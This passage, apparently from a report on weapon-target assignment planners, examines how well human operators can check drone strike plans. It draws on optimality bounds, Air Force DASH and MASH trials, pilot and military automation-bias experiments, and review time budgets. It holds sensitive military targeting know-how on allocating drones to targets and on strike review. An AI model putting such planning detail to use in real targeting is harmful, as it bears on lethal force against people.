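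The solver therefore starts with a few packages and temporarily allows fractions of them, such as half of one and half of another. From that solution it calculates a scarcity score for each drone, which is high if many targets compete for it. It then looks for a new package that would reduce a target's surviving value by more than the combined scores of the drones it uses. When no such package is left, the solver has a proved bound. Extra conditions, known as cuts, exclude fractional mixtures that no real plan could match, and branching resolves any fractions that remain.

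This speed applies to the standard formula and its close variants. Problems in which the planner must also choose routes and times are still much harder. *Optimal Solutions for the Moving Target Vehicle Routing Problem via Branch-and-Price* includes tests with 20 targets and three vehicles, far fewer than 10,000. In the study of floating targets, the solver ran out of time before proving optimality on six of the 18 problems, and the two hardest it finished took 26 and 39 minutes. An operator who hears that modern solvers prove optimality in seconds should ask whether that covers the routes and launch times or only the pairings.

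### What people add to a plan's quality

Even if no proof is available in time, an experienced person might recognise a poor plan or suggest a better one. Researchers have tested this in several ways, mostly on problems other than weapon-target assignment.

In *Comparing the Performance of Expert User Heuristics and an Integer Linear Program*, Ryan, Banerjee and colleagues studied the deck of an American aircraft carrier, where supervisors reschedule launches and landings without software when something breaks. The researchers consulted more than two dozen naval personnel and wrote down nine rules of thumb, such as changing the schedule as little as possible and spreading the work evenly over the catapults. In a simulation with three kinds of emergency, one person then rescheduled either by the experts' rules or with a planner that used integer programming, a standard exact technique. They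 ran the simulation 30 times for each method.

The experts' rules did better on 11 of 17 measures, the planner did better on three, and three showed no significant difference. The result was less decisive than these counts suggest. On total mission length, each did better in one scenario and they tied in the third, with differences of about a minute in missions of roughly 45 to 55 minutes. The researchers also had to create the measures themselves because the navy had none.

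The planner lost to the experts' rules even though its search worked well. It stopped after half a second, but its plans were optimal in one scenario and within about 2 per cent of optimal in the other two, according to its own objective function. In the most complex scenario, it changed the landing order of almost every aircraft, and each change added a little time that the planner did not account for. The experts' rules moved the aircraft with a fuel leak to the front and left the others in order. Missions lasted 47.2 minutes on average with the planner and 45.9 with the experts' rules, the same as with an unchanged schedule. Proving that the planner's plan was optimal under its objective function would not have shortened its missions.

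The experts were also more cautious. In the landing scenario, their rules moved an aircraft with a fuel leak forward 11 places, while the planner moved it forward one. The planner finished about a minute sooner and still landed the aircraft safely. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the experts may have left more margin than they needed, but also that their caution protects against unforeseen events. Thirty simulation runs are hardly enough to tell which is right, because rare accidents may not occur in any of them.

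People can also help a search by giving it better starting plans. In *Interplay of Human and AI Solvers on a Planning Problem*, Ameri, Miloradović and colleagues asked 16 people to plan missions for underwater vehicles on a map. The largest missions had 32 tasks and four vehicles, and participants had ten minutes for each. The researchers gave the same missions to a genetic algorithm, which keeps a collection of plans, changes them at random and favours those that score best. It started some runs from random plans or a plan that needed improving, and others from the participants' plans.

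Human help made no difference on the smallest missions, probably because the algorithm was already finding the optimum. On the larger ones, the algorithm usually beat people working alone, but the two together did best. In one exercise, which was to improve an existing plan for 21 tasks and three vehicles, the median cost fell from 54,000 to 49,000 when the algorithm started from human plans. Its runs without human help had all ended at nearly the same cost, so anyone who took that consistency as a sign of a good plan would have been too confident. Some participants' plans broke the rules, for example by leaving out a task, but on one mission several of these plans led to the best results.

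The researchers think people notice geometric patterns on the map that the algorithm doesn't use. They also think people's advantage would probably disappear if the algorithm had more computing time. The participants had help a real operator would lack, because the screen showed how far their plan was from the best one the algorithm had found in two hours.

The experiment suggests that an operator who doubts a plan can test it by sketching a different one, even a rough one, and letting the planner improve it. If the result beats the proposed plan, the operator has shown that a better plan exists. If the planner returns to the proposed plan from several very different sketches, the operator has stronger evidence that no better plan exists than repeated runs from the same start would give, but still no proof.

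The largest reported benefit comes from people guiding a planner during a mission. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes four simulated vehicles that searched for moving targets, tracked them and attacked hostile ones. The vehicles divided the tasks among themselves by bidding, and an operator could add search areas and change the proposed schedule. For comparison, one operator approved every schedule unchanged and never added a search area.

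People who worked with the planner found up to 50 per cent more targets and changed about 30 per cent of the schedules it proposed. They did not improve the tracking of known targets or destroy more hostile targets. This makes sense, because the planner could look only four steps ahead when it planned a search, while a person could see that a distant part of the map was still unexplored. Keeping a vehicle near a known target, however, needs quick, precise calculation.

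Cummings and colleagues based the 50 per cent figure on the nine of 31 participants who had followed the instruction to review new schedules when the software prompted them. These nine had also performed significantly better than the other 22, who ignored the prompts some or most of the time. The figure therefore shows what people can add if they cooperate well with a planner, and is a poor guide to what an average operator would add.

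How to divide the work between operator and software depends on what the operator can see and change. StrikeView is an experimental system for matching Tomahawk missiles to missions, and its designers tried three versions with 20 US Navy personnel. The first showed tables of missiles and missions and warned of mismatches, but left the matching to the operator. The second added automatic matching, and the operator could choose and rank the search criteria and edit the results. The third replaced the tables with graphics and offered only a few criteria, so the operator had to rely more on the software.

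Overall performance was similar with the first two versions and significantly worse with the third. Across several measures, however, *Human-Automation Collaboration in Complex Multivariate Resource Allocation Decision Support Systems* (Cummings and Bruni, 2010) found no clearly best way to share the work. It recommends weighing mission performance against other considerations, such as the operator's workload. The third version changed both the display and the choice of criteria, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the worse performance. But it gives some reason to keep the underlying data available to the operator. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009) reports that, in a later test, people used the automation more often under time pressure but didn't significantly change their strategies.

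None of these experiments had people judge whether a finished plan was optimal. The results support giving operators a way to propose alternatives, but they don't show that an operator's approval is evidence that the plan is the best available.

### When a small gap matters

Cummings and colleagues point out that planning software ranks one plan above another even if it scores only 1 per cent better, although the people who depend on the plan may find both equally good. Their display lit a button when the predicted improvement reached 10 per cent. Whether an improvement of either size deserves an operator's attention depends partly on how accurate the success probabilities are.

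Suppose the example plan sends two drones to each of ten targets, each target is worth 100, and each drone has a 0.5 chance of success. The expected surviving value is 10 × 25 = 250. If each drone's true chance is 0.45, the expected surviving value rises to 302.5, which is 21 per cent higher. A gap of 1 per cent is only 2.5 points, which looks trivial compared with that 52.5-point error.

But an error that affects all the drones equally would raise the surviving value of a competing plan too, and might leave the ranking unchanged. When two plans share most of their lines, only errors in the lines that differ can change which plan is better. Suppose the competing plan differs by a swap of two drones and scores 2.5 points better. Four success probabilities then matter, one for each of the two drones at each of the two targets. If each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05,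 it adds about 100 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5 points of uncertainty. For all four, the standard deviation of the difference is

$$\sqrt{4 \times 2.5^2} = 5$$

If the errors are normally distributed, there is about a 31 per cent chance that the plan with the worse score is actually better. If the difference were 12.5 points, or 5 per cent, the chance would be below 1 per cent. With probabilities this accurate, a 1 per cent difference is therefore a weak reason to prefer a plan, while a 5 per cent difference is a strong one. If the probabilities were less accurate, the difference would have to be larger to be a strong reason. The earlier example of 10 successes in 20 strikes gave a standard error of about 0.11, more than twice what this calculation assumes.

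Expressing the gap in drones may make it easier to judge. A third drone at any of these targets would gain 12.5 points, so a gap of 5 per cent wastes about as much as leaving one drone on the ground, and a gap of 1 per cent wastes a fifth of a drone. Few commanders would delay an urgent strike to recover a fifth of a drone. Over 100 such plans, however, an average loss of 1 per cent wastes the equivalent of 20 drones, because the losses add up even though any one plan is uncertain. The staff therefore have good reason to improve the planner between operations, even if an operator should seldom reject a plan over a 1 per cent gap.

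Uncertain probabilities also make the chosen plan look better than it is. Suppose a drone has a true chance of 0.5 against each of ten equally valuable targets, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the planner picks the target with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about 0.58, because the planner tends to choose the target whose chance the staff overestimated most. A more thorough search doesn't fix this and can make it worse, since it finds more of the overestimates. Before an operator rejects a plan because another scores slightly higher, it is worth recalculating both with slightly different probabilities. If their ranking keeps changing, the estimates don't support preferring either plan.

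When several plans score almost equally well, the operator can also choose between them on other grounds, such as the civilian harm that attackers must compare under Article 57(3). Software can find the least harmful plan among those within 5 per cent of the best by treating the score as a hard constraint. It first finds the lowest possible surviving value, say 250, and then minimises expected civilian harm among the plans that leave at most 262.5. Suppose the proposed plan has an expected 0.9 civilian deaths. If the software finds a plan in that range with 0.3, the operator has a strong reason to send the proposed plan back. If it proves that no plan in the range has fewer than 0.9, the commander knows that reducing the expected deaths below that would worsen the score by more than 5 per cent.

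## Finding what the planner's model left out

A bound, a second solver and a machine-checked proof all rely on the planner's own formula for scoring plans. If that formula leaves out something that matters, a plan can pass all three checks and still be bad.

Suppose the planner has to choose one of two drones for a target worth 100. Drone 1 finds its target with an infrared camera, which picks up heat. It has a 0.8 chance of success in clear weather but only 0.1 through cloud. Drone 2 uses radar and has a 0.6 chance in any weather. The planner stores one success probability for each drone, measured in clear weather, so it sends drone 1. If $c$ is the chance of cloud, drone 1's real chance of success is

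$$0.8(1-c) + 0.1c = 0.8 - 0.7c$$

This falls below 0.6 once the chance of cloud exceeds about 29 per cent. The plan is then feasible and optimal under the objective function, but worse than the alternative. Drone 1's figure is a correct measurement, unlike the 0.8 that the clerk copied, but the table has no entry for cloud.

Giving the planner a weather forecast may not be enough. If the forecast puts the chance of clear sky at 60 per cent and the planner treats the more likely outcome as certain, the planner will still send drone 1, whose real chance of success is 0.52. Cloud can also make every infrared drone in a plan fail together.

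A planner is brittle if it tends to give poor plans when something outside its model matters. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) traces brittleness to four causes. Designers can't foresee every situation. They may deliberately simplify the model to save time or money, or because the technology isn't good enough. They may misjudge how the software will behave in certain situations. They may also make mistakes when building it. Only the deliberate simplifications are easy to tell an operator about, because the designers know what they left out. A planner could come with a list of these, with entries such as "no weather" or "forecasts taken as fact".

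Searching harder can make a plan more brittle, because an optimal plan tends to use up any margin that the objective function doesn't reward. Suppose a planner looks for the shortest route, and its only rule about storms is to avoid the forecast storm area. The best route may run along the edge of that area, because a wider berth would use more fuel without improving the score. A person drawing the route would probably leave some room.

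The usual safeguard is to have a person review the plan using their own expertise before anyone acts on it. People probably call human judgment indispensable for this check more often than for any other, but the evidence that it works is mixed.

### The Air Force trials

The US Air Force has compared planning software with its own personnel in a series of two-week trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The second trial, in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025, was about choosing a weapon for a given target, which amounts to one line of a target-assignment plan. Six companies and an Air Force team watched crews do this without help and then built software for it.

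In an interview for The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force said the software generated ten options in roughly 8 seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the software's options would not have worked. For example, Claude said it proposed using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. He attributed this partly to the short preparation time, which left no room to build in checks.

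The official account, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), was more positive and reported that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90, removing over two-thirds of the invalid ones. This is encouraging because it suggests that a few missing factors can account for most of a planner's bad options. A programmer can add a factor once someone has identified it, but until then the same fault will recur in plan after plan.

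The number of options makes such faults hard to catch by reading. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds per solution, a person would need almost 17 hours to look through one company's output.

The third trial, in September 2025, had harder problems, from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled naval vessel. This time the software did much better than the people. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley (2026) reports for the Air Force that 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the people's. People took around 19 minutes, and the software took less than one.

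Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the trial, added several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately given the participants problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved other fields, such as electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including tables of how likely each weapon was to succeed. Because the real data are classified, these tables held approximations the participants had never worked with. People often forgot or misremembered what they had read, while the company behind the best tool had put all the data into a consistent form and translated the written parts for its software.

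These caveats mostly explain why people scored as low as 48 per cent. They would presumably do better on familiar problems with familiar weapons, though this trial doesn't show how much better. The 97 per cent also needs a caveat, because it was the best tool's score and depended on careful preparation, which someone would have to repeat in a war whenever the data changed.

The trial also gives little evidence that the software had overcome the problem with cloud. Henley reports that the simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced some of its effects by hand, such as delays and closed airfields. A factor missing from both the planner and the simulation can't lower a plan's score. The 97 per cent is therefore a useful measure of how well the plans fitted the exercise, but it doesn't measure brittleness, which concerns the differences between the exercise and the real world.

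In May 2026 the Air Force combined several tools in a larger trial called MASH. One program recommended what to do about a target, another ranked the weapons for doing it, and a third added whatever support the attack needed. When programs are linked this way, something one leaves out can also be missing from the next one's output. If the second program doesn't account for cloud, the third may arrange an escort and refuelling for an infrared weapon that can't detect its target.

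Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes the operators' task in MASH, which was to stress-test the software's logic and look for its limits while the developers sat right behind them. This is a sensible way to find missing factors, since an operator who notices one can tell a developer who can fix it. One captain said his team could finish five or six tasks with the software in the time one had taken without it. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said analysis of the data was still under way, and the early trends he described were about speed and the number of viable options.

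A further DASH trial in July 2026 included scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed during the exercise, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Ohlund said the programme was moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These should expose brittleness better than a fixed scenario whose data the developers can prepare in advance. Henley gives no accuracy figures for this trial.

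The published results of these trials cover how well people and software produce options, which is a different skill from spotting flaws in an option produced by software. General Claude did not say who noticed the infrared weapons or how long it took them. The evidence on how well people spot such flaws comes from older, smaller experiments.

### Thirty pilots and a poor route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 volunteer airline pilots a planner with a known gap in its model. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each worked through the same four cases, in which an aircraft already in the air had to get past bad weather.

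The pilots used three versions of the software, with ten pilots on each. In the first, they sketched routes by clicking waypoints on a map, and the software worked out the time, fuel and best altitudes. The second could also find the shortest route within limits that the pilot set on turbulence and rain. The third had all these tools and also displayed a suggested route as soon as the case began. All three versions included the same weather maps, for the current time and an hour ahead.

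The planner treated the weather forecast as fact. This mattered most in the third case, a summer flight from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas. Thunderstorms were scattered along the way, some reaching 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. If the pilot allowed no turbulence or rain, the planner proposed an eastern route between two severe storms. The forecast map showed a gap there, but summer storms over Texas are notoriously changeable, and these two could have merged. Layton and colleagues considered the eastern route a poor choice and a western one more reasonable. The planner proposed a western route if the pilot allowed light turbulence and rain.

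The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group made certain choices.

| Choice | Sketching only | Could ask for a route | Saw a route automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: the planner's route, close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: a slower route, south of the storm | 4 | 1 at most | 0 |
| Case 3: the planner's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 4: the shorter route, north of the storm | 5 | 5 | 7 |

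The third case is the one that other researchers remember. In a longer report on the same 30 pilots, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues wrote that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The counts were four pilots and one pilot. By a standard exact test, a gap at least that large would appear about 30 per cent of the time if the design made no difference, so the result is weak evidence on its own.

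The first case makes this more believable. The planner's route was reasonable but passed close to the forecast storm. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the planner chose it. Only two of the ten who sketched routes did, and six of the ten stayed further from the storm. A difference this large would very rarely occur by chance (p < 0.004).

Layton and colleagues asked the pilots to think aloud to find out what caused the difference. To draw a northern route, the sketchers had to decide at one waypoint whether to start turning back towards the destination. That made them zoom in, and they saw how close the direct line came to the storm. Several then asked what would happen if the storm moved further north than forecast. Most of the other pilots looked at the finished route on a map of the whole country, where it seemed fine. They had access to the same data, but nothing in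 their task prompted them to look closely at the part of the route where a forecast error would matter.

The pilots who accepted the eastern route in the third case had still thought about the problem. Nine of the ten who were automatically shown a suggestion worked out detailed routes on both sides of the weather, more than in either of the other groups. Several of them drew the western route and ruled it out because they noticed moderate turbulence on its last third. They could truthfully have said that they had considered an alternative, but they then accepted the planner's route without examining it in the same way. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route to the one he had just chosen.

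Sketching was no guarantee either. The one sketcher who took the eastern route did so without any suggestion, picking the better-looking waypoint at each step and never comparing whole routes.

In the second case, some sketchers left out the wind. A line of storms blocked the way from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago, and its southern part looked smaller. Four of the ten sketchers went south, into headwinds that added about 3 per cent to their fuel use and 8 minutes to the flight. Three sketchers never opened the wind map. The planner's model included wind, and the planner avoided the mistake. In the third case, one sketcher went all the way round the eastern side of the weather and used 24 per cent more fuel than the reasonable western route would have. A person working alone also has a simplified model, which may leave out things that the planner's includes.

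The fourth case had no right answer. The northern route around an isolated storm saved 3 minutes and about 2 per cent of the fuel, but the storm was drifting that way. Ten of the 30 pilots preferred the longer southern route. So an operator may reject a plan because the planner ignored something, or because the operator gives more weight to risk than the objective function does. Both can be good reasons, but a programmer can fix only the first by adding a missing factor. The commander has to decide how much weight to give risk.

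In a 1997 follow-up, Smith and colleagues added 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. They found that an early suggestion from the computer can change how people assess the situation, as well as how they judge possible solutions. A poor suggestion could push people strongly towards a poor decision. The effect is therefore not limited to pilots, who might be less used to planning whole routes.

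### Military planners and a missing option

Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, in *Weasel*, looked for the same effect among military personnel. The Weasel program listed what an enemy force might do next, given the terrain, the available intelligence and some rules about how that enemy usually behaved. Eighteen people from the US Army and Air Force used it. Five had at least six years' experience and counted as experts, and the other 13 had less.

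Each participant listed possible enemy actions in three scenarios, using a different procedure for each. In the third scenario, Weasel's list left out every case in which the enemy defended all the possible approaches. In two of the procedures, participants wrote their own list before seeing Weasel's, and could then either choose between the two lists or revise their own. In the other procedure, they saw Weasel's list first. Two evaluators with Army experience scored the final lists from 1 to 10.

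Some participants repeated Weasel's omission, but the paper is inconsistent about how many. It gives the number once as three out of 18 and twice as five, and says three of the five were experts. Five is probably right, and the "three" looks like the number of experts given by mistake. Only one person, a non-expert, left out the same cases when working without Weasel.

An organisation that measured only average quality would have concluded that Weasel was safe to use, although more than a quarter of its users had copied a serious gap. In the third scenario, Weasel's own list scored very poorly, yet people's lists were no worse on average with its help than without it. Over all three scenarios, the program clearly improved the less experienced participants' lists and made no significant difference to the experts' lists.

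Experience gave no visible protection against the mistake. Three of five experts made it, compared with two of 13 others, but this is weak evidence that experts are more vulnerable. If experience made no difference, the experts' share of the mistakes would still be this large about 10 per cent of the time. Layton and colleagues also found no apparent link between how well pilots did and how much they had flown.

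Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete list may be less dangerous than a single risky recommendation. That seems plausible, because someone can add to a list without rejecting anything on it. A target-assignment plan is normally a single recommendation, so it is more like the pilots' eastern route than like a list.

### Whether it helps to plan first

Reviewers are often advised to make their own plan before they look at the planner's. Hayes and colleagues cite the pilot research in support of this, where exploring the problem first seemed to make people less likely to accept the computer's flawed solution. They found no such benefit in their own study, where four of the five people who copied Weasel's omission had written their own list first.

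Neither result is conclusive. In the Weasel study, two of the three procedures began with the participant's own list, so even if the order made no difference, one would expect three or four of the five to have started that way, as they did.

The pilot study has a different weakness. The ten pilots who only sketched never received a suggestion from the planner, but the advice is about people who get one later. The second version came closest to a delayed recommendation, because pilots could study the weather before asking for a route. Three of those ten chose the poor route, only one fewer than among the ten who were shown it automatically.

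More worryingly, in the Weasel figures, at most one participant working alone left out the cases missing from Weasel's list, yet four who had started with their own list ended up without them. If both counts are right, at least three people listed those cases and then dropped them after seeing Weasel's list. Making a plan first gives the reviewer something to compare with the planner's, but the reviewer also has to trust it enough to ask why the two differ.

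The sketchers in the first case probably benefited less from the order of events than from where sketching made them look. Drawing a route leg by leg took them to the point where it passed the storm. Listing enemy actions has no comparable step that prompts a person to look for a missing entry. An operator with 20 drones and ten targets would need a long time to make a complete plan by hand, and might never consider the weather while doing it. It may be more useful for the operator to list three or four things that could ruin the plan before opening it, such as cloud over the targets or a convoy that moves early, and then check whether the planner's model includes them. None of these experiments tested that method, so it is only a reasonable guess.

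### Which omissions people notice

People seem most likely to notice a missing factor when one line of the plan conflicts with something they have known for years. For example, anyone who has worked with infrared weapons knows that cloud is a problem for them, and can spot the conflict from the weapon's name and a look at the sky. Knowledge picked up the same morning is less dependable. Participants in the third DASH trial forgot what was in the briefing documents.

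Operators are more likely to overlook what the planner's model left out when the plan looks right on the screen. The forecast map did show an open gap between the two storms, but it didn't show how uncertain the forecast was. Target-assignment displays can hide uncertainty in many similar ways. A vehicle's last known position can look as definite as a bridge's, and a success probability of 0.8 looks the same whether it comes from 400 strikes or a guess.

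Missing options are also hard to notice because there is no line to object to. Weasel's list contained nothing false for the people who copied it to notice. The rail bridge was missing in the same way when the planner chose the fuel depot over it.

Some habits protect operators from problems they haven't noticed. In the aircraft-carrier study, the experts habitually changed little, and so avoided a delay without having to know about it. The pilots who kept well away from the storm were similarly protected against forecast errors. Margins use up resources, such as the sketchers' extra fuel, but they protect against factors that nobody has thought of.

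### How far the old results carry over

The exact percentages from these studies mean little today. The samples were so small that four pilots out of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 12 to 74 per cent, and five participants out of 18 with about 10 to 53 per cent. The planners were also primitive by current standards. A modern planner could use the probability of each kind of weather instead of a single forecast, and would probably have rejected the eastern route.

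The way people adopted the planner's mistakes is more likely to still hold today. It depended on what the display led them to look at, and on their habit of rejecting an alternative for one fault without looking for faults in the planner's suggestion. Better software doesn't obviously change either of these, though it does change which factors are missing, and those that remain are likely to be more obscure than cloud. The pilots also had favourable conditions, with about an hour and a half for four cases that each involved a single aircraft. An operator with a minute for 20 drones would presumably examine the suggestion less.

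However, people at work don't automatically accept everything a planner suggests. When Alaska Airlines tried a route-planning program called Flyways for six months from mid-2020, its dispatchers accepted 32 per cent of the suggestions, according to Aerospace America. The figure doesn't show whether the suggestions they rejected were the bad ones, and a dispatcher who rejects two-thirds might still accept a dangerous one.

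Layton and colleagues proposed changes to the software that still make sense. The planner could show the best route on each side of a storm instead of a single recommendation, so the person has to look at the data to choose. It could also warn when a route passes close to a developing problem, or leave such routes out of its suggestions. They added that people might then fixate on the routes shown and overlook a better one that the computer had not found.

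The software could compare the two drones under both clear sky and cloud. Drone 2 gains 20 points less than drone 1 in clear sky and 50 points more under cloud. An operator who sees those two numbers can weigh them against the actual sky. The planner can make this comparison only if someone has included cloud in its model, and designers miss such factors too. Layton and colleagues had predicted that pilots with automatic suggestions would think less about errors in the forecast, and they built the third case to test this. They realised that the prediction also applied to their first case only when they saw how far north the sketchers had flown.

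## Reviewing in limited time and testing the review

An operator may have only a few minutes to review a plan for 20 drones. Doing the checks described so far by hand would take far longer.

### A five-minute budget

Even a very quick operator would run out of time. The 120 single-line constraint checks in the example plan take 4 minutes at 2 seconds each instead of 10. The 370 possible reassignments and swaps take about 31 minutes to check at 5 seconds each. After those 35 minutes, the operator still wouldn't know whether any of the ten targets matches its database entry.

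Software can run both sets of checks in well under a second. The table shows one way to divide a five-minute review that follows the checks. All the times are assumptions, and a unit would need to replace them with times measured on its own operators.

| Check | Who does it | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints on single drones, pairs and timing | Software; the operator reads the violations and the smallest margins | 20 seconds |
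| Whether a better plan exists | Software; the operator reads the optimality gap | 10 seconds |
| Priority coverage and total risk | Software adds them up; the operator compares them with the commander's limits | 20 seconds |
| A less harmful plan with nearly the same score | Software searches; the operator chooses | 40 seconds |
| What each of the ten targets is now | Operator, with dated evidence and software that shows changes | 150 seconds |
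| Conditions the planner's model leaves out | Operator | 60 seconds |

The operator spends half the time on the targets, at 15 seconds each. If the screen shows an old and a new image together, that might be enough to notice a football pitch beside a supposed military building, but not to find out who uses an ordinary warehouse. Most of this work doesn't depend on the plan, so the operator can examine the ten targets while the planner is still running, or hours earlier, and then look only for changes when the plan arrives. An operator with only one minute has to work this way, because at that pace one minute covers only four targets.

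The time spent on review should also depend on the circumstances. In *A “Trust But Verify” Design for Course of Action Displays*, St. John, Manes and Osga describe software that helps a naval officer choose an aircraft to intercept an intruder. They argue that such software's failures are often partly predictable, so users can check more deeply when there is a reason to. The reason may lie in the data, the algorithm or the user. For example, a data link may be down, the algorithm may date from before a new aircraft entered service, or the user may be exhausted.

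Fatigue can be a reason for or against relying on the software. St. John and colleagues note that tired users may do well to rely on imperfect software, because it will probably perform better than they do. This makes sense for adding up risks, but if a tired operator stops looking at the targets, nobody checks them. Their paper describes a preliminary design and doesn't show that its users catch more errors.

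The table also allows no time for resolving alarms. By the earlier estimate, harmless mismatches between databases could trigger an alarm in about 40 per cent of plans, and each alarm may take minutes to resolve. A unit could have a second person resolve alarms, or hold the affected lines while the operator reviews the rest.

Planning software can also produce plans faster than anyone can review them, as the 8 seconds for ten options in the DASH trial suggests. If a new plan arrives every four minutes and each review takes five, the operator will review only 12 of the 15 plans that arrive in an hour. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* reports a simulation with three rates of replanning, in which rapid replanning could overload operators and make the whole system perform worse. Poor performance coincided with disagreement among operators about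 when to accept a prompt to consider a new plan. A rule could settle that in advance, for example by holding back any new plan that improves the score by less than 5 per cent.

Showing only the lines that have changed would save time too, but it can hide a drop in a target's coverage. If two drones with a 0.5 chance each share a target and the new plan moves one of them away, the target's chance of destruction falls from 75 to 50 per cent, yet the other drone's line stays the same. The software therefore has to recalculate the totals and mark every target whose coverage has changed.

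### What spot checks miss

An operator who is short of time may examine a few lines and approve the rest. If $b$ of the 20 lines are bad and the operator examines $k$ lines chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one bad line is

$$1 - \binom{20-b}{k} \Big/ \binom{20}{k}$$

| Lines examined | Chance of finding a single bad line | Chance of finding at least one of two |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 45% |
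| 10 | 50% | 76% |
| 15 | 75% | 95% |
| 19 | 95% | 100% |

An operator who examines five lines will therefore miss a single bad one three times out of four. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, the operator has to examine 19 lines, which is no longer a spot check. These figures hold only if the operator recognises every bad line on sight. An operator who recognises 80 per cent of bad lines and examines five would find a single bad one only 20 per cent of the time.

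Spot checks are much better at revealing a planner that keeps making mistakes. If every plan contains one bad line, an operator who examines five lines in each of ten plans has a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one. The staff would learn that the planner is faulty, but probably after several bad plans had been approved.

Choosing which lines to check deliberately helps if the operator knows where errors tend to be. Sensible places to start are the lines with the oldest evidence, the smallest margins or the most people nearby. One or two random lines are still worth adding, because errors that nobody expected can't be found by ranking known risks. No sample of lines will show that the top target has no drone or that all the drones depend on one relay.

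### When the deadline moves

Boussemart and colleagues studied what people do when they suddenly have less time. Their participants, most of them MIT students, used StrikeView to match Tomahawk missiles to missions. Each worked through two five-minute scenarios. In one, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the missions' priorities, leaving 90 seconds to redo the plan.

The researchers analysed data from 16 people. The odds of calling the automatic matching tool were twice as high in the scenario with new orders (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Doubling the odds raises a 50 per cent chance to 67 per cent, for example. Performance, measured by the missions covered and the quality of the matches, did not change significantly.

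Boussemart and colleagues suggest that either the automation made up for the lost time or the pressure was too mild to matter. The sample of 16 people may also have been too small to reveal a moderate loss.

The tool's matches always met the hard constraints but usually weren't optimal, and the researchers told all participants this during training. Some then refused to use the tool because they thought they could do better by hand, and the change in orders seemed to hurt them most. The participant who did best under pressure considered the tool good enough, ran it after the new orders arrived, and then changed the assignment of a pair of missiles. Several others said afterwards that they should have used the tool but had been under too much pressure to think of it. The researchers expect that people who had been through such a change before would have coped better, which is a good reason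 to rehearse it.

Those participants were making plans. The task in Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* was closer to a review, because people accepted or rejected the software's advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They were less accurate and felt a heavier workload when they had 12 seconds instead of 25. Showing more of the software's reasoning improved accuracy but did not make up for the lost time.

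At 25 seconds a line, the example plan would take more than eight minutes to review. The budget above allows 15 seconds per target, which is closer to the faster pace, so a unit should test that figure before adopting it.

### What happens when time runs out

An operator who hasn't finished reviewing the plan can hold it, approve part of it or reject it. The commander should decide beforehand which of these applies, since the StrikeView participants struggled to think of a fallback under pressure.

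Holding keeps the drones waiting while the review continues. For a planned strike on a fixed target, this is usually the right default. A fuel depot will still be there in ten minutes, and launching because a timer ran out is hard to reconcile with the duty under Article 57 to do everything feasible to verify a target. Holding has greater drawbacks if the target can move or the drones are already in the air and draining their batteries.

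Partial approval is hard because the lines of a plan depend on one another. In the earlier radar example, drone 3 has to destroy the radar first, so approving only drones 4 to 12 would send nine drones towards a working radar. The operator should therefore approve groups of lines that can be carried out without the rest, and the software should rerun the feasibility checker and recalculate the totals for the lines that remain in the plan.

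Rejecting the plan makes sense when the operator has found a fault that affects all of it. The operator also has to give the reason, because a planner with the same data and formula is likely to return the same plan. If operators also press "reject" when they run out of time, the staff should record those cases separately. Otherwise those rejections will look like evidence of faults in the planner.

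In missile defence, waiting may be the most dangerous choice. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) describes an arrangement in which the operator can override the system until a critical time limit, after which the defence acts automatically. Doing nothing therefore counts as approval, so most of the human judgment has to go into the rules on what the system may shoot at.

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, tested a similar arrangement for strikes. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones in two 30-minute sessions. Nine of the 12 were Air Force officers or members of an officer-training programme. Three people used each of four versions of the software:

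- a table of times, with the person ordering every strike;
- a timeline with the same information;
- a timeline that also flagged busy periods and recommended delaying certain strikes;
- a timeline with software that armed and fired by itself unless the person vetoed the action, with up to 30 seconds' notice.

The veto version did best on several measures. In the busier session, its users scored significantly higher than those who received recommendations, but not significantly higher than the other two groups. Its drones also spent the least time waiting for attention, though only the difference from the table version was significant at the 5 per cent level.

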